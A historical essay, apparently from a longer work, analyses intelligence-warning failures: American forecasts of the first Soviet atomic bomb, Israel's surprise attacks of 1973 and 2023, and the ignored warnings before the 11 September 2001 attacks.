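Thirty tons of calcium a month could yield as much as 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts believed the Soviets had 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which at that rate would have run out in less than four years. Either the Soviets had more ore than that, or they were ordering far more calcium than they could use. In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but then reasoned that the known ore could not support such a project.

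In mid-1949 the calcium and ore figures still disagreed. The stock of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts based their estimate on a single large reactor instead of two.

Lowenhaupt calls this "hubris", because nobody considered that the Soviets might have planned with full knowledge and that the American ore figures might be wrong. Steury offers another explanation: scientifically trained analysts were used to hard data and uneasy with reports from covert sources. That probably helps explain the early reaction, but it is less convincing after 1947, when the evidence from Bitterfeld included shipping papers and a laboratory analysis, while the ore figures were extrapolated from old surveys.

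Burr writes that ORE failed to consider the calcium evidence. That claim is too strong if it covers the nuclear specialists, who used the calcium data in their estimates as fast as they could collate them. In 1948 British and American officers planned to sabotage the Soviet reactors by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the calcium. The plan lapsed after the plant stopped distilling for a year and the British agent there lost his nerve. The specialists accepted the calcium as proof of a bomb project, but where it conflicted with the geologists' conclusions, they sided with the geologists.

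Better use of the evidence would have weakened the main argument for delay and likely moved the most probable date closer to the earliest one. It would have helped less with the earliest date, because calcium orders showed the scale of the Soviet project more clearly than its progress. The one hint about progress came in February 1947, soon after the first reactor started, when the Soviets sent Bitterfeld more realistic purity requirements. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to a smaller experiment.

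### Who came closer?

Few forecasters outside the CIA expected a bomb as early as 1949. The table compares the CIA's forecast with others recorded by Gordin, Steury and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
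| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Early 1946 | Within about three years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953 |

The British committee also relied mainly on the shortage of uranium, yet its estimated date for the bomb was two and a half years earlier than the CIA's. According to *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014), Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, and after the test he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. His contempt resembles American views of Japanese pilots in 1941.

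Groves had better information than almost anyone, but his forecast was off by more than a decade. In 1945 he consulted American industrialists. One DuPont official told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont's president said they would need at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviets would need a decade even with complete American blueprints, and he stressed the huge number of drawings for the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But those plants separated uranium-235, and the Soviets could build a plutonium bomb without copying them.

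Houghton calls Groves's error a classic case of mirror-imaging. The term fits Groves's assumption that the Soviets would need the same factories as the Americans, but not his estimate of their speed, since he expected them to take several times as long. Langmuir also reasoned from the American war effort, but he had visited the Soviet Union in 1945 and thought highly of its scientists. Guesses ranged from two years to never, so somebody was bound to come close. Still, the accuracy of Langmuir's guess suggests that the American timetable was less misleading than the belief that the Soviets would fall far behind it.

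Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the Soviet bomb. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the American plants and how little uranium was left for anyone else, and Gordin thinks he was right that these were the main obstacles. But Groves did not allow for Stalin's ability to force the whole economy toward the bomb, however much civilians suffered.

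After the Soviet test, the chemist Harold Urey spoke for American scientists in Time's *Striking Twelve*: "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." They had correctly predicted that secrecy would not preserve the American monopoly for long, but most forecasts that gave a date were too late. Historians disagree about why. In a later book, Houghton blamed the break-up of the centralised intelligence effort that Groves had run during the war. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues reply that central control would only have reinforced a mistaken consensus, and two of them blame the exclusion of independent scientists. Their objection to Houghton is sound, but including more scientists would not have guaranteed a more accurate forecast. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in April 1948 that the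 Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come", a forecast he later called "a bad guess".

Wartime intelligence on Germany had erred in the opposite direction. Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers, recounts how Groves and others discounted signs that Germany had no significant bomb programme and attributed the lack of evidence to German secrecy. When analysts found no trace of Soviet reactor-grade graphite, they instead gave more weight to the slower heavy-water route. Americans admired German science but looked down on Soviet science. Missing a German bomb in wartime would also have been disastrous, while a false alarm would have done little harm.

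### Was the error only a few months?

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the CIA had made an "error of a few months" and had not been taken by surprise. Five days earlier, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the test came several months before the chiefs' earliest estimates, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack*.

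Even measured from mid-1950, the date Hillenkoetter used, the estimate was ten months late. But he had told Truman that a bomb by then was only remotely possible and that the most probable date was mid-1953, which was off by nearly four years. The committee's chairman read the mid-1953 date aloud at the hearing, and a Republican senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

The range that the CIA's analysts gave is no defence either, because the August 1949 test fell outside it. Stanley Hornbeck's odds against war with Japan had at least allowed for the possibility of war. Hillenkoetter could more fairly have argued, as one congressman did for him, that the Soviet Union was an exceptionally hard intelligence target.

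### How the United States detected the test

American intelligence did much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's Chief of Staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted such a system to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, although analysts thought a test was years away.

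On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The long run of false alarms did less harm than at Pearl Harbor because the staff, unlike the officers there, had weeks to check each alert by sending up more planes and analysing the dust.

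On 9 September Hillenkoetter sent Truman the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which put an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes and also mentioned volcanoes and gases from Hanford. Laboratories then identified a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to the last days of August. Truman announced the news on 23 September, which surprised the Soviets because they had not known that the Americans could detect a test. Three days before the announcement, ORE had issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this error to how disconnected ORE's analysts had become from scientific intelligence.

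### A reassuring judgment that was right

ORE's main and consistent message in these years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. This view was unpopular in Washington and helped to isolate the office, but Steury reports that later research has vindicated it. Another CIA historian considers this calming influence ORE's most important contribution. If Hillenkoetter had responded to critics by making every estimate more alarming, he might have improved the forecast of when the Soviets would get the bomb but worsened ORE's sounder judgment of their intentions.

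Steury suggests that confidence about Soviet intentions led ORE to pay less attention to the bomb. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to Soviet atomic energy. After the test, air force intelligence quickly went to the other extreme and judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, when they had hardly any bombs. ORE also failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950, and by the end of that year the CIA had abolished the office.

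## Why did Israel misjudge the threat in 1973 and again in 2023?

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had good sources on Egypt in 1973, whereas the Americans who estimated the date of the first Soviet bomb had almost no information about that project. Aman had reports from an agent close to President Anwar Sadat, listening devices near Cairo and observers along the Suez Canal. Yet it gave less than ten hours' notice before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than Aman had expected. Israel won the war, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

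The short notice mattered because Israel relied on reservists, who needed time to reach their units and then the front. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, notes that Israel had one division in Sinai against an invading force of five, and that its reserves had to travel more than 250 kilometres to the canal.

### The conception

A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed much of the 1973 failure on two beliefs that Israelis call "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Israeli analysts did not expect Egypt to receive the aircraft until 1974 or 1975, so they concluded that neither country was likely to attack in 1973.

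The conception began as good intelligence. Oren writes that it came from Egyptian documents and discussions that Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat and the son-in-law of the previous president, passed to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. But in 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had. His army would cross the canal, hold a strip of Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and use the shock to start negotiations. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, later said that he had reported this change. Eli Zeira, who headed Aman, denied it.

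Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes the conception more loosely, as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. This error involved some mirror-imaging, because Israelis thought of winning as taking and keeping ground, whereas Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still gain at the negotiating table. Unlike the commission's version, which was once true and went out of date, the looser version was an Israeli assumption about what Sadat wanted.

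By early October both Arab armies had massed at the front in numbers that the commission called unprecedented. Aman explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise, since Egypt had held similar exercises before. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan had secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in "pre-jump positions" (Oren 2022, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*). Intelligence officers in Northern Command and the navy thought they were watching preparations for war, but their assessments did not reach Aman's leaders. On the night of 4 October Aman intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he could not clearly explain it. On 5 October Aman still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low".

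Each explanation was reasonable by itself. By 5 October, however, Aman needed separate innocent explanations for the Egyptian and Syrian buildups and had none for the departure of the Soviet families, while a joint attack would have explained all three.

Aman had a fairly good picture of what the Egyptian and Syrian armies could do. Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev, argued afterwards that this picture should have been enough to make the government mobilise. They erred toward reassurance about intentions. Documents from before the war weaken their defence, because they show that the two men willingly judged Egypt's intentions as well as its capabilities.

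### The alarm of spring 1973

Much of Aman's confidence came from an earlier alarm. In May 1973 the Egyptian army held a large canal-crossing exercise. Marwan and King Hussein both warned that the exercise was cover for an attack, according to the political scientist Janice Gross Stein (Stein 2024, *Bringing Politics Back In*). Zeira thought war unlikely, but David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, took the danger seriously enough to prepare for it. Dayan told the general staff that May to be ready for war in the second half of the summer. The army declared an alert, Blue-White, and sped up the formation of new units. Egypt did not attack, and the army ended the alert in August.

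In his memoirs, Sadat quotes Dayan as saying that Egypt had twice made him mobilise, at a cost of ten million dollars each time, so he did not take the third occasion seriously. Sadat had reason to embellish this story and may have done so. Either way, the alert probably damaged its supporters' credibility more than Israel's finances. Zeira had resisted the alarm and turned out to be right, so his colleagues had reason to defer to him in October. Elazar had prepared for a war that did not come, and Marwan's warning had proved wrong. Trust in the listening devices near Cairo grew because they had supplied the critical evidence that the exercise was not cover for an attack.

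One correct forecast of peace was weak evidence of good judgment, though, since the Foreign Office man who missed both world wars was right the rest of the time. Elazar may not even have been wrong. Sadat wrote that he had been bluffing in May, but other accounts say he had planned an attack and postponed it, which would have looked the same from Israel. Oren writes that Sadat could have called off the October attack too if Israel had mobilised in time.

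### The listening devices and the agent

Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises research by the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph on the listening devices that Israelis called the "special means of collection". According to one of his sources, they ran on batteries and were attached to telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. They reportedly picked up both telephone calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Egypt got hold of one a few months before the war. To protect the others, Israeli officials restricted their use and gave Zeira sole authority to switch them on.

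Egypt began its exercise on 1 October, and Israeli officers repeatedly begged Zeira to activate the devices. Wilson Quarterly reports that he refused until the morning of 6 October. Stein adds that he allowed a test on 4 October, then had the system turned off again. When his superiors asked on 5 October what it had picked up, he answered that the lines were "absolutely quiet" and did not mention that it was off. Meir later testified that knowing about the devices had made her confident she would be warned. Naval intelligence officers in Hawaii were also reassured by the silence of Japan's carriers in 1941, but nobody had misled them about their own equipment.

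Zeira told the Agranat Commission that such sources were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. Bar-Joseph calls his reason for not using them "a mystery which is not likely to be fully solved". One plausible reason is that using the devices risked exposing them, and Zeira thought war too unlikely to justify that risk. Zeira has rejected this criticism. What the devices would have revealed is also uncertain, since the short test gave no sign of an attack.

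Marwan gave the warning that finally moved the government when he met Zamir in London on the night of 5 October. At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00. Meir ordered a full mobilisation. She rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first because she believed Israel would then get no American aid, as she told her ministers in a meeting recorded in Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. The attack came at 14.00, and the commission found that the four-hour error further disrupted the defence, particularly along the canal.

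In 1993 Zeira claimed that Marwan had been a double agent, but most Israeli intelligence officers dismiss the idea. A late warning could have protected a double agent's cover, but it also gave Israel a morning to mobilise, which was a serious disadvantage for Egypt.

American intelligence made much the same mistake. On 31 May 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that, if diplomacy remained deadlocked, war by autumn would become "a better than even bet". By the end of September, after a quiet summer, the bureau no longer pressed the point. On 6 October the agencies' joint Watch Committee met after the fighting had started and still found no hard evidence of a co-ordinated offensive. In their own post-mortem, dated December 1973, the agencies called their conclusions "simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong, even though the information had been "plentiful, ominous, and often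 accurate". American analysts took comfort from Israel's calm because they knew that Israel had more to lose and better sources, so the agreement between the two countries' services was weaker evidence than it looked.

### The Agranat Commission and its critics

The commission heard 58 witnesses and published its first report on 1 April 1974. Besides the conception, it blamed Zeira's promise that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The army had built its defence plans on this promise, but the commission found no grounds for it. The commission also objected that ministers had heard only one view, because only Aman assessed intelligence for the government.

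The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar, but Elazar's fault was partly separate from Aman's. It thought he should have proposed a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even though Egypt's intentions were unclear. This implied that the army had set its warning threshold too high. With so few regular troops at the front, even a modest chance of war justified calling up some reserves.

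The commission did not blame Dayan personally, because he had followed his generals' advice, and it praised Meir for mobilising on the morning the war began. Elazar protested that the commission had not judged him and Dayan by the same criteria. His objection had merit, since both men had relied on Aman's estimate. Many Israelis also could not understand why the commission had treated the two men differently, and Meir resigned on 10 April.

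Oren argues that the commission sacrificed the generals to protect the politicians. He reports that one member, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, had asked Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before he agreed to serve. Oren also doubts that the conception explains the surprise. By his account, Israel's leaders set aside Aman's "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war and treated an attack as possible. They did not call up the reserves because they were sure that the regular army could hold off an attack, and because mobilising three weeks before an election seemed worse than waiting.

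Stein describes the same hours differently. She writes that Meir and Dayan kept questioning Aman's estimate and accepted it because they thought the devices were on and had picked up nothing. Meir's testimony supports Stein, although Meir had an obvious interest in showing that others had misled her. Both accounts fit the leaders' decision to put the standing army on alert without calling up the reserves. Oren is probably right about their faith in the regular army. Nobody had tested that faith properly. The commission found that the army had no detailed plan for regular troops alone to stop a full attack on both fronts.

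Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals, above all Zeira. Wilson Quarterly mentions a psychological study which found that he had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority. If Zeira's character was decisive, we can learn less from the case about warning agencies in general. But he had held the post for only a year and had inherited the conception, and he probably would not have left the devices off unless he believed it. The conception still seems the best explanation of Aman's estimate. Zeira's conduct helps to explain why ministers accepted the estimate, and their trust in the regular army explains why they prepared so little for the possibility that the estimate was wrong.

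### October 2023

Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack. It fired more than 4,000 rockets and sent several thousand fighters across the border in over 100 places. More than 1,200 people died, and the attackers took about 250 hostages.

Israeli intelligence had again relied on two beliefs: that Hamas was deterred, and that it could not mount a large attack. It believed Hamas was deterred mostly because Hamas had stayed out of the fighting when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. But a group saving its strength for a bigger attack would have stayed out too. Hamas apparently also staged conversations for Israeli eavesdroppers to hear. As Stein points out, Aman had better evidence in 1973, when it could at least listen to Egyptian officers explaining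 why they were waiting.

Aman already had evidence against the second belief. In April 2022 its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, obtained a Hamas attack plan that Israelis call Jericho Wall. The plan called for a barrage of rockets, after which drones would knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border fence and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles would capture military outposts and villages. It gave no date. Senior officers, including the head of Aman, received briefings on the plan, but intelligence leaders dismissed it as unrealistic. Aman had judged Egypt's military strength fairly well in 1973, but in 2023 it misjudged both Hamas's capabilities and its intentions.

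Several junior people judged the threat much more accurately. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email in which a sergeant in Unit 8200 warned, shortly before the attack, that Hamas had forces that had practised the plan and was determined to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Young women who watched the border from army posts reported that Hamas was flying drones close to the fence and had built a replica of an Israeli observation post to train against. Their superiors dismissed them too. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer is thought to have firmly rejected the possibility of such a raid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*.

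Hanauer and Connell conclude that 7 October was "not entirely an intelligence failure", because working-level analysts had seen the danger and their leaders would not listen. This understates Aman's failure, since many of the people who dismissed the warnings were intelligence officers themselves. Governments act on what an agency tells them, so an accurate warning doesn't help them if it stays inside the agency.

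A false alarm preceded the 2023 attack as well. That September, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited raid around Yom Kippur was so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused but sent extra infantry to the border. When nothing happened, confidence in deterrence grew. Stein takes this account from the Israeli press, and the army denies that it received any warnings or considered a strike.

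Confidence in deterrence also affected where Israel looked for danger. In the months before the attack, Aman collected less intelligence on the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders and concentrated on rockets and other capabilities. Only three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. Commanders trusted a 40-mile barrier that cost more than a billion dollars, although the army had apparently never tested it. On the morning of the attack, Israel had about 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the Gaza border, compared with 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank.

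During the night of 6 October 2023, intelligence officers noticed that a Hamas commander seemed to be preparing a raid and that Hamas had activated hundreds of phones with Israeli SIM cards. One of Unit 8200's collection systems broke down at 11 p.m. and did not work again until 5 a.m. The senior officers who conferred by telephone that night apparently did not know this, so the lack of further signs may have reassured them more than it should have. They judged that Hamas was holding an exercise or, at worst, planning a small kidnapping raid. They sent a few special teams south and did not inform Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

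### Did politics cause the surprise?

Stein thinks psychology and organisation explain only part of the failure in 2023. The government Netanyahu formed in December 2022 depended on two far-right parties whose priority was Jewish settlement in the West Bank. A quiet Gaza suited them, so ministers had little reason to ask whether Hamas was deterred.

They did hear broader warnings. In March and July 2023 Amit Sa'ar, Aman's head of research, wrote to Netanyahu about the conflict within Israel over the government's judicial reforms. In the first letter he warned that it made the country look weak and was encouraging Iran, Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah to act. In July the head of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, told Netanyahu that "war is coming". Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and let it be known that he wanted detailed information before hearing more. He was in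 effect complaining of threat inflation. The warnings were broadly right, but they did not single out Gaza, and Aman still considered Hamas deterred even while it was warning of war.

Stein's argument explains the deployment of troops better than the original misjudgment. Aman had Jericho Wall eight months before the new government took office, and the chief of staff who served from 2019 also believed that Hamas was deterred. Stein claims only that politicians did not want to challenge the estimate, not that they caused it. It is uncertain whether a challenge would have helped. In 1973 ministers questioned Aman repeatedly and the attack still surprised them, although Stein can fairly reply that Zeira gave them a misleading answer.

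Israel does not yet have a report on 2023 comparable to the Agranat Commission's on 1973. The army published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025, which confirmed that it had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities. Planners had assumed that Hamas could invade through at most eight points on the border, but it had more than sixty routes. The inquiries also found that Hamas had come close to attacking on three earlier occasions, so some of the quiet that reassured Israeli officers may have come only because Hamas had postponed an attack. In November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the inquiries inadequate.

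Another general, Roni Numa, now leads a team examining the handling of Jericho Wall. In Arutz Sheva's *How the Intelligence Failure Was Born* (2026), he says the team aims to understand why the defence establishment failed for years to recognise Hamas's plans, and he criticises reliance on technology in place of expertise in language and culture. Zeira made a similar point about 1973, admitting that he should have brought people who understood Arab culture into Aman's research department.

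Who saw the plan is still disputed. Stein reports that it never reached the prime minister, the defence minister or the army's top commanders, although some officers claim to have sent it to their offices. Bergman and Robovitz (2026), in *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, a reply to Netanyahu's 55-page account, maintain that the plan did reach him and that the Mossad had judged Hamas not to be deterred. If they are right, the failure included communication and response as well as analysis. A state commission could settle the matter. Netanyahu long opposed one, but in November 2026 a newly elected parliament took the first step towards creating it, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

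### What the repetition shows

Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, had studied its 1973 failure perhaps more closely than any other service has studied a failure. After the Agranat report, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry built up their own research staffs so that Aman would no longer be the only source of assessments. Aman set up a department, which Israelis call the Devil's Advocate, to argue against its prevailing assessments. Aman's chiefs talked constantly about open debate and the danger of fixed ideas.

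These reforms did produce dissent in 2023. Israeli television reported that the head of the Devil's Advocate department warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. But someone whose job is to disagree will be wrong most of the time, so his colleagues learn, usually rightly, to discount him. Knowing that a conception can be fatal doesn't help analysts much, because they need working assumptions to interpret anything and can't feel which ones are false.

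In both years, Israeli intelligence thought an attack was unlikely and so looked less hard for evidence that one was coming. In 1973 Zeira left his best devices off, apparently because he thought war too unlikely to risk exposing them. Before the 2023 attack, Aman cut its collection on Hamas commanders because it thought Hamas was deterred. Errors toward alarm are easier to correct in this respect, because frightened agencies tend to look harder. The lesson is to keep collecting on a danger even after analysts have decided it is remote, although the spending is hard to defend in a quiet year.

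The burden of acting on a warning explains less in 2023 than in 1973. Meir's government would have had to call up civilians across the country shortly before an election. In 2023 a few more battalions near the fence might have saved many lives, and the army had sent some there only weeks before. It moved them away again for reasons that included the need for troops in the West Bank and a wish not to provoke Hamas, but these persuaded only people who already thought a large attack impossible.

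Two disastrous misses in fifty years do not by themselves prove that Aman leans toward reassurance, because they leave out the times it correctly forecast peace. Aman has also erred toward alarm. When Sadat, who had surprised the agency in 1973, flew to Israel in November 1977 to begin peace talks, Aman assessed that the visit might be part of a deception.

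## Were the attacks of 11 September 2001 a failure to warn or a failure to act?

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Aman's chiefs thought an attack unlikely in both 1973 and 2023, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, had spent much of the summer of 2001 expecting one.

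Few people outside government knew this at first. *Pearl Harbor Redux*, an essay Foreign Policy In Focus published a month after the attacks, called it "mind-boggling" that the CIA had given policymakers no urgent warning. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry, published many of the secret warnings, and the argument shifted to why those warnings had done so little to protect the country.

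Jack Davis, of the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning describes a danger in broad terms so that officials can decide how well to prepare. Tactical warning is meant to detect a particular attack in time to stop it. Before September 2001, American leaders had plenty of strategic warning but no tactical warning of the plot, only a few leads that might have produced it.

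### The strategic warnings

On 4 December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, Tenet wrote in a memo: "We are at war. I want no resources or people spared in this effort." According to *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, a 9/11 Commission staff report, he addressed the memo to several CIA officials and to Joan Dempsey, his deputy for the wider intelligence community, who faxed it to the heads of the major agencies. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that Tenet meant everyone else. Almost everyone the staff interviewed had never seen the memo or had learned of it only after the attacks.

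The warnings of 2001 reached more people. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, traces them month by month. Between 20 January and 10 September, the President's Daily Brief, a secret digest for George W. Bush and a few senior officials, carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden. On 22 June the CIA told its station chiefs abroad that al-Qaeda might attempt a suicide attack on an American target within days. An advisory later that month gave a high probability of near-term "spectacular" attacks with many casualties. On 28 June Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that he and analysts at four agencies thought a major attack "likely in July". On 5 July the CIA told Attorney General John Ashcroft that al-Qaeda's preparations were nearly or fully complete and that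 he should expect little further warning.

The government acted on this abroad. Central Command put troops in six countries on their highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. The United States also began operations involving 20 countries against al-Qaeda cells.

The government did much less at home. On 2 July the FBI told federal agencies and local police that it had "no information indicating a credible threat of terrorist attack in the United States". It added that it could not rule one out, and asked for "extreme vigilance" without suggesting any particular step. Three days later the CIA briefed officials about the threat, including some from the aviation, immigration and customs services. They left believing that they could tell their superiors but could not send advisories to the field. The immigration service's representative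 asked for a summary she could share, but never got one.

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered in the brief of 6 August with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the first that year about an attack at home. Most of its evidence dated from 1997 to 1999, including bin Laden's television interviews and a failed plot to bomb Los Angeles airport. The CIA could not confirm a 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft and trade the hostages for prisoners. But it wrote that the FBI had since seen "patterns of suspicious activity in this country consistent with preparations for hijackings" or other attacks, including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. The article also mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden, and a caller who told an American embassy in May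 that bin Laden supporters were in the United States planning an attack with explosives. It gave no date or specific target.

Bush told the Commission that the article was historical. Most of it was, but two of the analysts who worked on it had wanted to convey that the danger was current and serious. Bush also remembered finding the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and no one checked what the investigations involved, so the most famous warning of the summer may have partly reassured him.

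Ashcroft and the head of the FBI did not receive the president's brief. The next day they received a version for a wider group of officials, which kept the title but left out the hijackings, the surveillance, the call and the investigations. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that the article led the White House to hold any meeting about an attack in the United States.

### The leads inside the United States

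In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents on terrorism squads in New York. He warned that bin Laden might be making a "coordinated effort" to place students in American flight schools, because an unusual number of people who interested investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He recommended listing the schools, contacting them, discussing his theory with other intelligence agencies, and seeking visa information on applicants. Headquarters did none of this, and the managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks. The agent mainly feared bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. The Commission doubted that his recommendations would have uncovered the plot, but thought the memo might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

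That lead concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating him on 15 August, and immigration officers soon arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but officials at headquarters thought there was not enough evidence for a warrant. One of these officials complained that the request was meant to get people "spun up". A Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the official said that was not going to happen.

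Tenet heard about Moussaoui's arrest on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The next day the CIA cabled London and Paris about a possible "suicide hijacker". On 4 September the FBI sent the known facts to the CIA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and four other agencies, but it left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. Tenet saw no link to al-Qaeda at the time and regarded the matter as the FBI's, so he did not raise it with the White House. Even Tenet, the most alarmed official in Washington, did not connect the arrest with the summer's warnings, so it is hard to blame the lapse on people who had not read them.

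The CIA had also lost track of two future hijackers. In January 2000 it knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia, held an American visa. In March it received a cable reporting that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI. Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000, got a new visa a year later and returned on 4 July 2001, when Clarke and the FBI's counterterrorism chief were particularly worried about an attack.

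An FBI analyst working at the CIA worked this out in August, and both names went on the watchlist on 24 August. Four days later the FBI asked its New York office to find Mihdhar, but labelled the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. An agent already investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer *Cole* wanted to help, but a headquarters analyst told him, wrongly, that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

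The Commission thought that more effort might have found the two men, since they were using their real names, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. It thought that watchlisting by itself was less likely to have stopped the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped before when some of its operatives failed to enter the country.

### The Commission's diagnosis

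In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It counted the lack of a full intelligence estimate of the terrorist threat as part of the failure of imagination. In a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of July 1995, the intelligence agencies had predicted attacks inside the United States and listed Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. They updated it in 1997 but produced no further NIE on terrorism before 11 September.

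The 1997 update was also thin. By then the CIA had learned that bin Laden ran his own organisation and had probably been attacking Americans for years, but the update called him a "terrorist financier", mentioned him in three sentences and did not name al-Qaeda. When the staff report came out, intelligence officials defended the update, telling the Associated Press that bin Laden appeared on the first page with a caution about attacks on American soil (The Washington Times, 2004). This is true, but the sentence grouped him with Iran and described a possible "portent" of more attacks. Their defence shows that the update warned about him, but not that it explained how dangerous he had become.

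John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, thought the Commission gave too much weight to estimates. They take a long time to write, he said, and negotiation between agencies weakens their judgments. He believed the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA unit responsible for the subject, had produced far more analysis than any new estimate could have contained. But the center had too few analysts and gave priority to supporting operations. By 1998 one analyst had written a comprehensive paper on bin Laden's organisation. Her supervisor judged it unpublishable and divided it among four other analysts. Two of the resulting papers took more than two years to appear, and the other two were unfinished on 11 September. The head of a new branch for strategic assessment started work on 10 September.

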